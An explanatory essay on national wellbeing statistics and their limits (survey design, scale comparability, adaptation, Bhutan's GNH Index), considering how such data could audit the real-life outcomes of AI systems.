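# National wellbeing statistics and the auditing of AI outcomes

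## What do national wellbeing statistics measure, and what would auditing AI with them mean?

Governments publish national wellbeing statistics to show how well people live, as well as how much they earn or produce. Some come from records such as death registers and police counts, and others from surveys that ask people to rate their own lives, usually from 0 to 10. Bhutan, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have each built a national programme around such figures.

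National wellbeing statistics might have a new use in auditing artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems answer people's questions, rank their job applications and keep them company, and testers usually examine what these systems produce. A wellbeing audit would instead examine the people affected, checking independently whether a system or policy has made their lives better or worse, against criteria fixed beforehand. Whether national statistics could support such an audit depends on what they measure and what standard of evidence the audit requires.

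### What people report about their own lives

Subjective wellbeing means people's own reports of how good their lives are and how they feel. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that recommends statistical standards to its members, divides it into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia (OECD, 2025).

Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life as a whole, or of some part of it, rather than a report of their mood. The OECD recommends that survey designers with room for only one question ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"), and the answer is their life satisfaction.

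Affect is the technical word for feelings, which surveys ask about over a short, definite period. British surveys use the question in the Government Statistical Service's *Personal wellbeing harmonised standard*, "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" An average of several thousand answers is much more informative than one person's answer, because yesterday may have been an unusual day for that person, such as a birthday or a funeral. The OECD advises against using its set of questions about yesterday's feelings in any survey of fewer than 2,000 people.

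Eudaimonia, a term from Greek philosophy, refers to the sense that one is living well and with some purpose. The OECD asks how far people feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile". *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people without paid work, separates eudaimonia from subjective wellbeing, as psychologists often do, though others include it.

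The same review gives a good reason to ask about more than one of these. An evaluator who asked only how people felt yesterday would miss most of the harm from involuntary job loss, because people who lose their jobs this way report much lower life satisfaction while their day-to-day feelings often stay about the same.

Objective indicators record conditions that an outsider could check, such as life expectancy, income or the number of homicides. Income is still objective when people report it themselves in an interview. The OECD limits subjective wellbeing to people's judgements and feelings about their own lives, so it excludes other opinions, such as trust in government.

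### From the complaint about GDP to the UN's 31 indicators

Governments adopted these measures because they were dissatisfied with gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services an economy produces in a given period. Simon Kuznets, one of the economists who devised national accounting, warned in the 1930s that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". GDP leaves out unpaid care, who gets the income, and what production does to rivers and forests. It also measures free digital services poorly, so a free chatbot may add little to GDP directly, whether it leaves its users happier or lonelier.

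The complaint gained official recognition in France on 14 September 2009, when a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi delivered its findings to President Nicolas Sarkozy, as INSEE's *Two years after the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi report* recounts. The commission recommended that statisticians add quality of life, inequality and sustainability to the usual economic indicators. It also asked them to collect subjective wellbeing data in official surveys, which few did at the time.

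Bhutan wrote Gross National Happiness into its constitution in 2008. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) added four questions on personal wellbeing to its Annual Population Survey in April 2011, and New Zealand's government presented its first wellbeing budget in 2019. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries asked about life satisfaction in a nationally representative household survey. The question spread faster than agreement on how to use it. In *The role and use of official statistics in measuring wellbeing*, Allin (2022), the former director of the British programme, criticises all these initiatives for making it easier to learn how to measure wellbeing than why to measure it or how the results are meant to be used.

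The most recent attempt at a common standard comes from the United Nations. Member states asked for it in 2024, the Secretary-General appointed a panel of economists and statisticians in May 2025, and the panel published its final report a year later. The report, the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), proposes 31 indicators under four headings: foundational principles (peace, human rights and respect for the planet), current wellbeing, equity and inclusion, and sustainability and resilience. Close to half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted in 2015, so many countries already collect them. The list includes life satisfaction and the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day. Some indicators pair a fact with a perception, such as the homicide rate and the share of people who feel safe walking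 alone after dark. The group wants governments to set up national versions by 2027 and the UN to report on every country each year from then on, but neither is obliged to do so yet. In November 2026 the United Nations (2026) resumed talks, facilitated by Spain and Malaysia, that should lead to a General Assembly resolution.

The report mentions AI only briefly. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP uses it as an example of what GDP can hide, since AI could speed up productivity growth but also bring mass unemployment and new weapons. The group calls it "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone. It also recommends using AI to help process data, and compares AI's possible effects on daily life with those of the printing press and the internet. However, its list of indicators has no entry for AI. The closest is the share of people with computing skills, which the group says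 does not fully capture who gains and who is at risk from digital change.

The omission follows from the group's rule of including only outcomes and leaving out what it calls enablers, such as technological capacity. The rule is defensible because if AI makes people lonelier or richer, the figures for loneliness and income should change. But they will also change when anything else makes people lonelier or richer, and the group proposes no audit that would isolate AI's contribution.

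### One number or many

The 31 indicators form a dashboard, a set of indicators published side by side and not combined into one number. Britain's full set of 59 national wellbeing measures is another. A composite index combines many indicators into one number using chosen weights and thresholds. Examples are Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index and the UN's Human Development Index, which gives equal weight to health, education and income.

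When some indicators rise and others fall, a dashboard doesn't show whether a country is better off overall. An index gives an overall answer, but that answer depends on the weights. Suppose a country's health score rises from 60 to 70 while its education score falls from 70 to 62. With equal weights, the index rises from 65 to 66. If education counts twice as much as health, the index falls from 66.7 to 64.7. More data wouldn't settle which result is right, because choosing weights requires a judgment about how much each indicator matters. This is also true of choosing equal weights, which the UN group describes as "essentially arbitrary".

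The group discussed possible headline indices at length but failed to agree on any. Its report sketches two for illustration. One adjusts household income for how equally a country distributes it. The other makes the same adjustment and also subtracts for poor results in areas such as health and environmental quality. Governments have since split in much the same way, with some wanting no headline number, some a few, and some a single index.

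Anyone who audits an AI system faces this choice between a dashboard and an index with money at stake. A company that reports on a dashboard can draw attention to whichever indicator improved. If it reports an index, a rise in its users' income can cancel out a rise in their loneliness, so the published figure doesn't show the harm. Setting the criteria in advance partly protects against both problems.

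### Three uses of the same data

Tracking a trend is the least demanding use of wellbeing data. The ONS asks a large sample the same question every quarter and compares the averages. ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) gives mean life satisfaction as 7.5 in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 7.7 in the same quarter of 2019 and 7.3 in the same quarter of 2021. The fall since 2019 is statistically significant, which means that chance differences in who answered would rarely produce one so large. The averages alone don't show what caused it, because a pandemic, a surge in prices and the arrival of AI chatbots all happened within those seven years.

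Identifying a cause requires a comparison, and research on unemployment shows how difficult it can be to make a good one. Unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs, so comparing people with and without work provides only weak evidence that job loss causes unhappiness. Chan and colleagues therefore give particular weight to studies of plant closures and mass layoffs, which put people out of work regardless of how happy they were. These studies suggest that job loss does affect wellbeing.

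Holding someone to account for a change in wellbeing requires knowing what caused it and who is responsible for that cause. A minister could claim credit for the 0.2-point rise in British life satisfaction since early 2021, but the comparison starts in a pandemic winter. Allin counts accountability among the proper purposes of official statistics, which should give the public an accurate picture even where politicians would prefer a different one. Accountability is also the use that most tempts people to improve the number instead of the thing it measures, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

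### What makes a check an audit

Public auditors have long experience with the accountability use, and their standards show how much it involves. *ISSAI 100*, the basic standard of INTOSAI, the international association of state audit offices, requires criteria and three parties, namely an auditor, a party responsible for the matter under audit, and the users who will rely on the result. In the United States, federal standards from the Government Accountability Office have divided an audit finding into criteria, condition, cause and effect, with corrective action to follow.

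For a wellbeing audit, these reduce to five parts. A hypothetical employment office that gives job seekers an AI adviser can illustrate them.

- **A criterion** is the standard that the auditor will judge by, such as "after six months, life satisfaction among people offered the adviser is no lower than it would otherwise have been".
- **Evidence** is what the auditor gathers to test it, here survey answers from the job seekers.
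- **Attribution** is the step from "their lives got worse" to "the adviser made them worse".
- **An independent auditor** is one whom neither the office nor the adviser's maker can reward or punish for the answer.
- **A consequence** is what must follow from a bad result: the office changes the adviser, withdraws it, or at least has to explain itself in public.

National wellbeing programmes provide strong evidence, because they publish large, careful surveys on a fixed timetable and statistical offices usually have some protection from ministers. But the surveys are not designed to attribute changes in wellbeing to particular causes. How the results are used varies by country. In Britain, Allin found that the statistics were open to all but not "presented or used in any active way". GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024) treats accountability as central, since audits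 help hold officials responsible for the public resources in their care. By that standard, a published average is useful information, but it is not an audit if nobody has to respond to it.

### Testing outputs and auditing outcomes

Most testing of AI systems examines their outputs. For example, a tester might give an AI employment adviser a thousand questions about benefit rules, grade the answers, and report that 97% were correct. The tester can do this before release, repeat it the next day, and run the same questions through a rival product. If the score is poor, the fault is in the system or its instructions.

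Outcomes in people's lives are harder to test. They take months to appear, they come after release, and nobody can rerun the same six months with the same people. They also depend on how people use the AI, which a test of its answers would not detect. For example, job seekers might receive faultless advice but stop visiting the office, where they used to meet others in their position. Or they might get mediocre advice and feel better because they could ask for help at midnight.

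An AI system may affect people who never use it. If employers replace clerks with AI, the clerks' life satisfaction is part of the outcome, but no transcript of the AI's work will contain it. An auditor therefore has to measure exposure separately, where exposure means how much a person uses an AI system or is affected by it. Output tests don't require this measurement because the tester chooses the inputs.

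### Reading an effect

Suppose the employment office picks 1,000 of its 2,000 job seekers at random and gives them the adviser. Over six months, their average life satisfaction rises from 5.9 to 6.4, an apparent gain of 0.5 points. But the average for the other 1,000 also rises, from 5.9 to 6.2, perhaps because there are more vacancies in spring.

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the system. Nobody can observe it, but the second group is a fair substitute because only chance decided who was in each group. On this evidence, the adviser added 0.2 points, and the other 0.3 would have come without it.

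The standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely answers are spread, helps to judge whether 0.2 is large. If the SD is 2 points, typically about two-thirds of people answer within 2 points of the average, and the adviser's effect is 0.2 divided by 2, or 0.1 SD. Researchers can then compare this with an effect on a loneliness scale that runs from 20 to 80, where a point means something different.

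Chance may still have put slightly more cheerful people in one group. A confidence interval expresses that doubt as a range around the estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. For two groups of size *n* the usual approximation is

difference ± 1.96 × SD × √(2/*n*)

which gives 0.2 ± 0.18 here, or a range from 0.02 to 0.38. The adviser probably helped, though perhaps by next to nothing. With 250 people in each group, the same difference would carry an interval from −0.15 to 0.55. That range has room for a modest harm, no effect at all, or a benefit more than twice the estimate, and an auditor could neither clear the adviser on it nor condemn it.

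## How far can self-reported wellbeing be trusted?

The calculation for the employment office took every answer at face value. *The comparability of subjective scales*, a paper from the Happier Lives Institute, a non-profit that compares charities by their effects on wellbeing, gives two conditions that must hold for an average of such answers to mean what it appears to mean. Every one-point step must stand for the same change in feeling, and each number must mean the same thing to different people and at different times. Researchers have had to test this indirectly, because nobody can observe another person's satisfaction.

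### Whether the answers carry information

The easiest way to test self-reported wellbeing is to ask the same people twice. Critics of wellbeing surveys point to older studies in which the two sets of answers usually correlated at about 0.4, and at no more than 0.6 even within a single one-hour interview (1 would be a perfect match). Replication Index, a psychologist's blog, replies that single survey questions typically have a reliability of about 0.6, give or take 0.2, so wellbeing questions are not unusual. That seems right, but at a reliability of 0.6, about 40% of the variation in people's answers is random error. Such errors largely average out in a large survey, but an auditor could not rely on these answers to tell whether a single user was worse off.

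Another check is to ask friends and relatives to rate a person's wellbeing. Their ratings tend to agree only moderately with the person's own, and when the two differ it is hard to know which is wrong, since outsiders see circumstances more easily than feelings. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) tells survey designers never to let one member of a household answer these questions for another.

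Later behaviour is a harder test, because scores picked at random shouldn't predict what people go on to do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used three surveys that return to the same people every year: Germany's from 1984 to 2018, Britain's from 1996 to 2020 and Australia's from 2001 to 2020, with roughly 700,000 observations in all. They tested whether people's satisfaction with their housing, partner, job or health in one year predicted whether they moved house, separated, left the job or went into hospital by the next. They then tried to predict the same events from a set of economic and social facts, including income, employment, education, marital status and number of children.

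The single satisfaction number predicted better than the model with all the other facts in 9 of the 12 comparisons, mostly by narrow margins. For German house moves, it explained 9.1% of the variation, against 8.9% for the other model. Its clearest advantage was for British job changes, at 4.4% against 2.0%. Two of the three comparisons where it did worse were for hospital visits, even though the other model contained no objective health data and should have been easy to beat.

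In all three countries, people became less likely to leave as their satisfaction rose, and the relationship was close to a straight line, though less so for separations. Kaiser and Oswald take this as a sign that people space the numbers on the scale fairly evenly. The evidence is suggestive, but a straight line could also appear if people used the scale unevenly and an unevenness in their tendency to leave happened to offset it. The study also covers only satisfaction with parts of life, in three rich countries, so an auditor of workplace AI could rely on it more confidently when asking about job satisfaction than when asking about life as a whole.

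There is also evidence that whole-life ratings predict later outcomes. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* describes a 2001 study in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years, and a 2012 study linking life satisfaction in adolescence to income in adulthood. These findings make it very hard to maintain that the answers are meaningless, though they don't show that a 7 is exactly one unit better than a 6.

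### Interview mode, season and question order

Average self-reported wellbeing can contain real information and still change for reasons unrelated to people's lives, even without sampling error or deliberately falsified answers. People interviewed by telephone report higher wellbeing than people interviewed in person, and several studies find lower reported wellbeing online, though the OECD notes that the online difference may be small or not statistically significant. If a chatbot company surveyed its users in an app and compared them with a national average from telephone interviews, its users might look less happy only because they answered in an app.

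The day people are asked affects their reported feelings much more than their life evaluations. *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (Deaton, 2011) analysed a Gallup telephone poll of 1,000 Americans a day from January 2008 to the end of 2010. Gallup asked people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. Average ladder answers barely varied by day of the week. Reports of enjoyment, worry and stress were all better at weekends, slightly better on Valentine's Day and a good deal better around Christmas. A company that measured its users' moods in November and again in late December would probably find an improvement even if its product had no effect.

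The largest distortion in the Gallup data came from the questionnaire. Through 2008, an election year, interviewers asked about voting and the president before asking people to place themselves on the ladder. From 6 January 2009, Gallup asked only a random half of its sample the political questions. That half placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower than the other half, a gap about as large as the entire fall in the ladder average during 2008, the year Lehman Brothers collapsed. By Deaton's estimate, three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the average by as much.

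On 6 April Gallup added a question between the political questions and the ladder question, asking whether people were satisfied with their personal life today. The gap shrank to less than 0.1 of a rung, but the new question also caused the largest rise in the national average in the three years, on a day when nothing much had happened. In the uncorrected figures, Americans appeared to have more than recovered from the financial crisis by the spring of 2009, while unemployment was still rising. They had not fully recovered by the end of 2010 in Deaton's corrected series.

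About sixteen questions after the ladder, people who had heard the political questions were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living, so moving the wellbeing questions a little further down the page would not have solved the problem. *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation* (Deaton and Stone, 2016) found that a question about the direction of the country lowered life evaluation only among people who disapproved of that direction.

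Question order could distort comparisons between AI users and non-users. A survey might ask about AI and jobs before it asks about life satisfaction. If the earlier questions lower reported satisfaction only among people who dislike AI, and those people also use it less, users will appear more satisfied than non-users even if using AI has no effect on anyone's satisfaction. Giving both groups the same questionnaire wouldn't remove the gap.

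Some psychologists have concluded from results like these that people have no settled view of their lives and make one up when asked. The handbook chapter *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* argues that an answer can respond to context and still draw on stable information. Context even helped in *Unpacking the determinants of life satisfaction*, an experiment in which university students who first rated separate parts of their lives gave more reliable answers about their overall satisfaction. Those students also reported higher overall satisfaction, so if a survey added such ratings before the overall question, wellbeing would appear to rise only because the questionnaire had changed.

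### What the OECD tells survey designers to do

The OECD first published guidelines on measuring subjective wellbeing in 2013, and its 2025 update mostly keeps the advice on method but changes the questions. OECD statisticians cut the core set to three questions, shortened the longer sets on each part of subjective wellbeing and added a group of experimental questions.

The guidelines recommend asking about wellbeing straight after the screening questions that determine who takes part. If that is impossible, the wellbeing questions should at least not follow questions about income, politics, employment, crime or discrimination. Age and household size are safe to ask about first. A sentence or two introducing the wellbeing questions then serves the same purpose as Gallup's extra question.

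The OECD also wants surveys to run at least once a year, at the same time of year and across all days of the week. It still considers face-to-face interviews with printed answer cards ideal, but accepts that statistical offices increasingly mix methods to cut costs. Offices should report the method alongside the results and collect enough data to estimate its effect. When an office changes a question, it should ask separate samples the old and new versions at the same time, much as Gallup did in 2009.

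For most questions the guidelines recommend a scale from 0 to 10, with words only at the two ends. Numbers translate more consistently than phrases like "somewhat satisfied", and they encourage people to treat the steps as equal. The wording of the question matters too. Gallup's ladder and the OECD's satisfaction question both run from 0 to 10, and Deaton thought the ladder might be the purer measure of life evaluation because the word "satisfied" invites people to report their mood. But *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) bases its conclusion on the words that 1,581 British adults used when interpreting the ladder. An audit that used the ladder might therefore pick up an AI system's effect on people's status more readily than its effect on their friendships.

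### Can an average show which group is happier?

Even a perfectly run survey can show only that someone who answers 8 reports higher wellbeing than someone who answers 7, not how much higher. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that researchers therefore almost never know which of two groups has the higher average happiness.

Some surveys ask people whether they are not too happy, pretty happy or very happy. There is no limit to how unhappy someone who gives the lowest answer could be, or how happy someone who gives the highest could be, so even one person giving the lowest answer could be miserable enough to drag down a whole group's average. Group A is certain to have a higher average than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of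 B giving the middle one. The last condition is needed because people in A who give the middle answer could be barely happier than "not too happy", while those in B could be almost "very happy". Real groups include people who give each answer, so they don't meet these conditions.

Economists usually get round the problem by assuming that happiness follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Bond and Lang show that this rescues the ranking only if both groups have exactly the same spread. Write μ for a group's mean on the bell curve and σ for its standard deviation. If happiness really grows exponentially along that curve, at a rate *c*, the group's average becomes

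exp(*c*μ + ½*c*²σ²)

A wider spread now raises the average. If B has the lower mean but the wider spread, the two groups tie at *c* = 2(μ_A − μ_B)/(σ_B² − σ_A²), and B is ahead for any larger *c*. If B has the narrower spread, a large enough stretch at the bottom of the scale also puts B ahead.

An example with ten people is enough to show this. Suppose the step from 7 to 8 is three times as large as an ordinary step, perhaps because people are reluctant to answer above 7 until life is going really well. An answer of 8 then counts as 10, and lower answers keep their values.

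| Group | Answers | Average with equal steps | Average with the stretched step | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7 |
| B | 5, 6, 6, 8, 8 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 6 |

Nobody has changed an answer, and B has overtaken A.

In the empirical companion to the article, Bond and Lang (2018) tested whether nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, could be reversed by stretching parts of the happiness scale. None held without assumptions about how happiness is distributed, but the amount of stretching needed varied. One of the nine is the Easterlin paradox, in which average reported happiness has not risen with national income over the long run, although richer people are happier than poorer ones at any given time. For the United States, a transformation with *c* = 0.68, which stretches the bottom of the scale,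 is enough to cancel the slightly negative relationship between income and happiness. That is less skewed than the American income distribution, which corresponds to 1.29. A positive relationship that is significant at the 5% level requires *c* to reach 2.25, which is more skewed than the distribution of American wealth, at 1.68.

So the dispute is about how much stretching is believable. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, reply that people use these scales in a roughly linear way, which rules out more extreme stretching. In German survey data, they found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the variables of interest.

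They also supplied a test that any auditor could run: for each point on the scale, compare the share of each group that answers at or above it. If the same group leads at every point, no relabelling of the answers can reverse the ranking. In the table, everyone in A answers at least 7, compared with 40% of B. But 40% of B answer at least 8, and nobody in A does. Because the leading group changes, relabelling the answers could reverse the ranking.

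Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured how unevenly people space the numbers on a life satisfaction scale. They asked 1,127 British and American adults to rate their life satisfaction, then to drag sliders along a line until the gaps matched what they had meant by each number. On the paper's measure of unevenness, 0 means that all the gaps are equal and 1 means that a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average score was 0.174 after excluding people who failed attention and comprehension checks and adjusting for low effort. Three other methods gave similar results.

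By the same formula, the stretched scale in the table scores 0.167, so the reversal there requires no more unevenness than the average respondent showed. This comparison somewhat overstates the danger, because people space the numbers differently and some of the unevenness probably cancels out across a group. Still, a score of 0.174 is too large to ignore.

When the two researchers reran 73 published wellbeing papers, containing more than 28,000 estimates, they could reverse about a quarter of the results with a plausible amount of stretching and about 60% with unlimited stretching. This is considerably worse than the earlier German results suggested. Results from natural experiments were more robust, and so were precise estimates. Of the results significant at the 0.1% level, about 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under any amount of stretching. Results with a p-value between 0.01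 and 0.05 were highly vulnerable. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true effect.) The employment office's gain of 0.2 points is in this vulnerable group, with a p-value of about 0.025.

Comparisons of effect size were the least reliable. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the signs of the effects of income and unemployment were fairly robust, but that the ratio of the two effects could change substantially. Estimating how much extra income would make up for losing a job requires that ratio. An audit that weighs an AI system's financial benefits against the harm to people it displaces would depend on a similar figure, which I would trust much less than a finding that the displaced people were worse off.

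Medians avoid the stretching problem because the middle person in each group stays in the middle however anyone relabels the scale, so A keeps its lead in the table. But medians miss a great deal. If the two unhappiest people in B dropped to 0, B's median would still be 6. With only eleven possible answers, medians also tend to stay the same while averages move, which is why the OECD recommends reporting the mean, together with the share of people below a fixed threshold. That share is useful in an audit because it depends only on the order of the answers, so stretching the scale can't change it. Other economists have proposed using response times, because people answer faster when their feelings are far from the border between two answers.

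None of these replies fully addresses the possibility that groups use the scale differently. Bond and Lang tested whether groups report happiness in the same way wherever their data allowed, assuming a bell curve or a skewed version of one, and rejected that hypothesis every time. Lang told Medical Xpress (2019) that governments should look instead at indicators such as suicide, longevity and environmental damage. That is reasonable advice for a national government, but it would miss most of what might go wrong with an AI product, since a chatbot could make many people lonelier without visibly affecting death rates. *A Happy Probability* (2024) more practically suggests asking how close the answers come to true quantities, rather than whether they are true quantities. On present evidence, they are close enough to establish the direction of a large, well-identified effect, but often not of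 a small one.

### Adaptation and the changing meaning of a "7"

Amartya Sen's objection to happiness data would stand even if everyone used the scale perfectly. People who are hungry, ill and badly housed may still report being happy if they have learned "to take pleasures in small mercies". Sen objects to treating their deprivation as minor because they have adapted to it, though he doesn't deny that their happiness is good. Deaton agrees and thinks governments should not base policy on a measure affected by this kind of adaptation, but adds that how much it affects a given measure is an empirical question.

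Life evaluations reflect poverty more clearly than reported feelings do. Across countries, reports of happiness yesterday are only weakly related to national income, so people in very poor countries are often happy by this measure. But when people rated their lives on a ladder, the average was between 3 and 4 in Togo, Benin and Chad, against about 8 in Denmark. Poor people generally recognise that their lives are going badly, even when they enjoyed yesterday. Life evaluation is therefore the safer guide to lasting hardship, though not a complete one, and Bhutan's index gives subjective answers of all kinds relatively light weights.

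Adaptation means people really do come to feel better, or less bad. A flat line in a wellbeing chart might instead mean they have changed how they grade their lives. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) call this rescaling. Suppose the best life a person can imagine is worth 100 units of satisfaction and their own is worth 70, so they rate their life 7 out of 10. Twenty years later, their life is worth 77, but the best life they can imagine is now worth 110. They still answer 7, and the survey records no progress.

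Prati and Senik look for rescaling by asking people to rate an earlier period of their lives. If someone answered 7 five years ago but now rates that period as a 5, either their memory is faulty or their standards have risen. After allowing for memory errors, they rebuilt the American series from 1959 to 2008 and found that wellbeing had increased substantially, more or less in line with GDP depending on the assumptions. The same correction shows a fall in happiness during 2020, when reported life satisfaction barely moved despite the pandemic. It also shows a large loss among Ukrainians, whose average answer in 2023, after Russia's invasion, was the same as in 2018.

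These results are plausible, and in the Ukrainian case it is the uncorrected figure that is hard to believe. But the method assumes that people's memories are biased in the same way over decades, and Prati and Senik acknowledge that no study has definitively separated rescaling from adaptation. Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, avoids relying on memory by using events such as unemployment and bereavement as a fixed reference. If the scale has stretched, the same event should lower reported satisfaction by fewer points than it used to. In German data from 1991 to 2022, the average effect of five such events fell by about 35%. An event that once moved people by 1 point now moves them by 0.65, so if stretching explains the fall, each point covers about 1.5 times as much satisfaction as before. Harrison therefore estimates that true happiness could be up to 50% higher than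 reported. This assumes that the events affect people as much as they did in 1991, but separation or unemployment may now hurt less. Harrison adjusts for age and for how common each event is, but other social changes could also have reduced the effect.

A decline of 35% spread evenly over three decades is about 1.4% a year, which is too slow to matter much in a six-month study of an AI adviser. The pandemic result is more worrying, because it suggests that people can change their standards within a year when their circumstances change abruptly. AI could also shift people's standards by changing what they compare their lives with. A job seeker whose AI adviser describes careers they had never considered may raise their idea of a good life faster than their own life improves, and report no gain or even a loss. Standards could also fall, as in the problem Sen described. Someone who relies on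 a companion chatbot might gradually stop expecting much from other people, and report being satisfied with a life that includes very little human company.

Random assignment doesn't fix this, because the AI system changes only one group's standards. An auditor can at least look for the problem by asking people at the end of the study to re-rate their lives as they were at the start, and checking whether the new ratings differ more from the original ones among those who had the system. Questions about yesterday's feelings also help, since some researchers argue that rescaling affects ratings of life satisfaction but not of feelings. For the companion chatbot, the auditor would also want to know how many hours users spent with other people, regardless of how satisfied they said they were.

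## How does Bhutan calculate and use Gross National Happiness?

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness (GNH) Index avoids much of the trouble with satisfaction ratings by giving them little weight. It mostly measures whether people have what its designers think a good life requires, such as six years of schooling, enough sleep and safety from crime.

The fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, declared in 1972 that GNH mattered more than GDP. Wolfensberger (2003), in *Bhutan Looks to WTO to Lift the Happiness Index*, quotes the finance minister as saying in Geneva that the index "is rising every year", though nobody had yet calculated one. In 2005 the government asked the Centre for Bhutan Studies, a research institute in Thimphu, to develop indicators. The centre's first index, in 2008, had 72 indicators and counted people as happy only if they reached a sufficient level on every one, which nobody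 in the sample of 950 did.

The researchers then built 13 trial versions, with 15 to 173 indicators, before settling on the present design for their 2010 survey. They repeated the survey in 2015 and 2022. For the latest round, *GNH 2022* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2023) reports face-to-face interviews with 11,052 people aged 15 and over.

### From 33 thresholds to one number

The index uses the Alkire-Foster method, which the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised to measure poverty. The method counts how many things, such as schooling and decent housing, the same person lacks at once, whereas ordinary poverty statistics might give the share of people who lack each one. Bhutan's version counts how many things each person has enough of. *An Extensive Analysis of GNH Index* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2012) describes it in detail.

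The researchers turn the survey answers into 33 indicators in nine domains. They then apply a sufficiency threshold to each indicator, the level at which a person counts as having enough. The threshold is six years for schooling and 1.5 times the national poverty line for household income. The life satisfaction indicator adds up five ratings, covering health, living standard, occupation, relationships and work-life balance, whereas the usual life satisfaction question asks for one rating from 0 to 10. The total ranges from 5 to 25, with a threshold of 19. Nobody gets extra credit for exceeding a threshold, so a doctor with 20 years of education scores the same on schooling as someone who left after six.

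Some thresholds follow international or national standards. Others, such as the one for positive emotions, are value judgments that the researchers discussed with officials and village focus groups.

In the third step, the designers give each of the nine domains one-ninth of the total weight, because they consider the domains about equally important. They divide each domain's weight among its indicators as follows.

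| Domain | Indicators and their share of the domain |
|---|---|
| Psychological wellbeing | Life satisfaction 33%, spirituality 33%, positive emotions 17%, negative emotions 17% |
| Health | Healthy days 30%, disability 30%, mental health 30%, self-reported health 10% |
| Time use | Work 50%, sleep 50% |
| Education | Literacy 30%, schooling 30%, knowledge 20%, values 20% |
| Cultural diversity and resilience | Traditional craft skills 30%, cultural participation 30%, native language 20%, traditional etiquette 20% |
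| Good governance | Political participation 40%, services 40%, government performance 10%, fundamental rights 10% |
| Community vitality | Donations of time and money 30%, safety 30%, community relationships 20%, family 20% |
| Ecological diversity and resilience | Urban issues 40%, damage by wildlife 40%, ecological issues 10%, sense of responsibility for the environment 10% |
| Living standards | Income per person 33%, assets 33%, housing 33% |

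The indicators weighted at only 10% are the subjective ones outside psychological wellbeing. The designers feared that people's standards would shift as roads, electricity and literacy spread, making trends in these answers hard to interpret.

The researchers used subjective questions only where objective ones left a gap and the answers followed a believable pattern. Answers about self-reported health were believable because old people rated their health lower than young people did, and villagers lower than townspeople. Even so, self-reported health makes up only 1.1% of the index, compared with 5.6% for sleep. Six other indicators have a reduced weight of 20% within their domains because people might misunderstand the questions or hesitate to answer honestly. For example, interviewers asked about family life where relatives could not hear, but people may still have worried about being overheard.

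The index's designers count about 17% of its total weight as subjective, two-thirds of that in psychological wellbeing. This is a slight underestimate because they classify mental health as objective. According to the Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies' *GNH Indicators for GNH Index & GNH of Business Assessment*, mental health is measured with a 12-item questionnaire about feeling unhappy and depressed, or losing sleep over worry. Including it raises the subjective share to 20%.

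A person's score is the total weight of the indicators on which they have enough. Anyone who scores at least 66%, the equivalent of six full domains, counts as happy, and everyone else is "not yet happy". The designers decided not to require 100% again because an atheist may be happy without praying, and an old person may manage well without schooling. They also wanted to allow for errors in survey answers and for people's freedom to pursue some goods and neglect others.

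The index's designers considered cutoffs of 50%, 66% and 77%. They chose 66% partly because a 50% cutoff would have counted only about a tenth of the population as unhappy in 2010, and they worried that policy would neglect everyone else. They acknowledge that the final choice of weights is arbitrary and call the approach an experiment.

The last step combines two figures:

GNH Index = share happy + (share not yet happy × their average score)

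The formula treats everyone above the cutoff as if they had enough of everything. If a woman who scores 62% starts sleeping enough, her score rises to about 68% and her contribution to the index rises from 0.62 to 1. If her neighbour's score falls from 90% to 67%, the index doesn't change. An auditor who used this formula to assess an AI system could miss a lot of harm to people who had been doing well.

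### How the cutoff changes the answer

In 2022, 48.08% of people scored at least 66%. The other 51.92% had an average score of 57.89%, so the index was

0.4808 + (0.5192 × 0.5789) = 0.781

The centre also publishes the share and average score of each of four smaller groups, so readers can recalculate the index with the other two cutoffs.

| Group | Score | Share of people in 2022 | Average score |
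|---|---|---|---|
| Deeply happy | 77% or more | 9.53% | 80.89% |
| Extensively happy | 66% to 76.9% | 38.55% | 70.77% |
| Narrowly happy | 50% to 65.9% | 45.53% | 59.67% |
| Unhappy | Below 50% | 6.39% | 45.24% |

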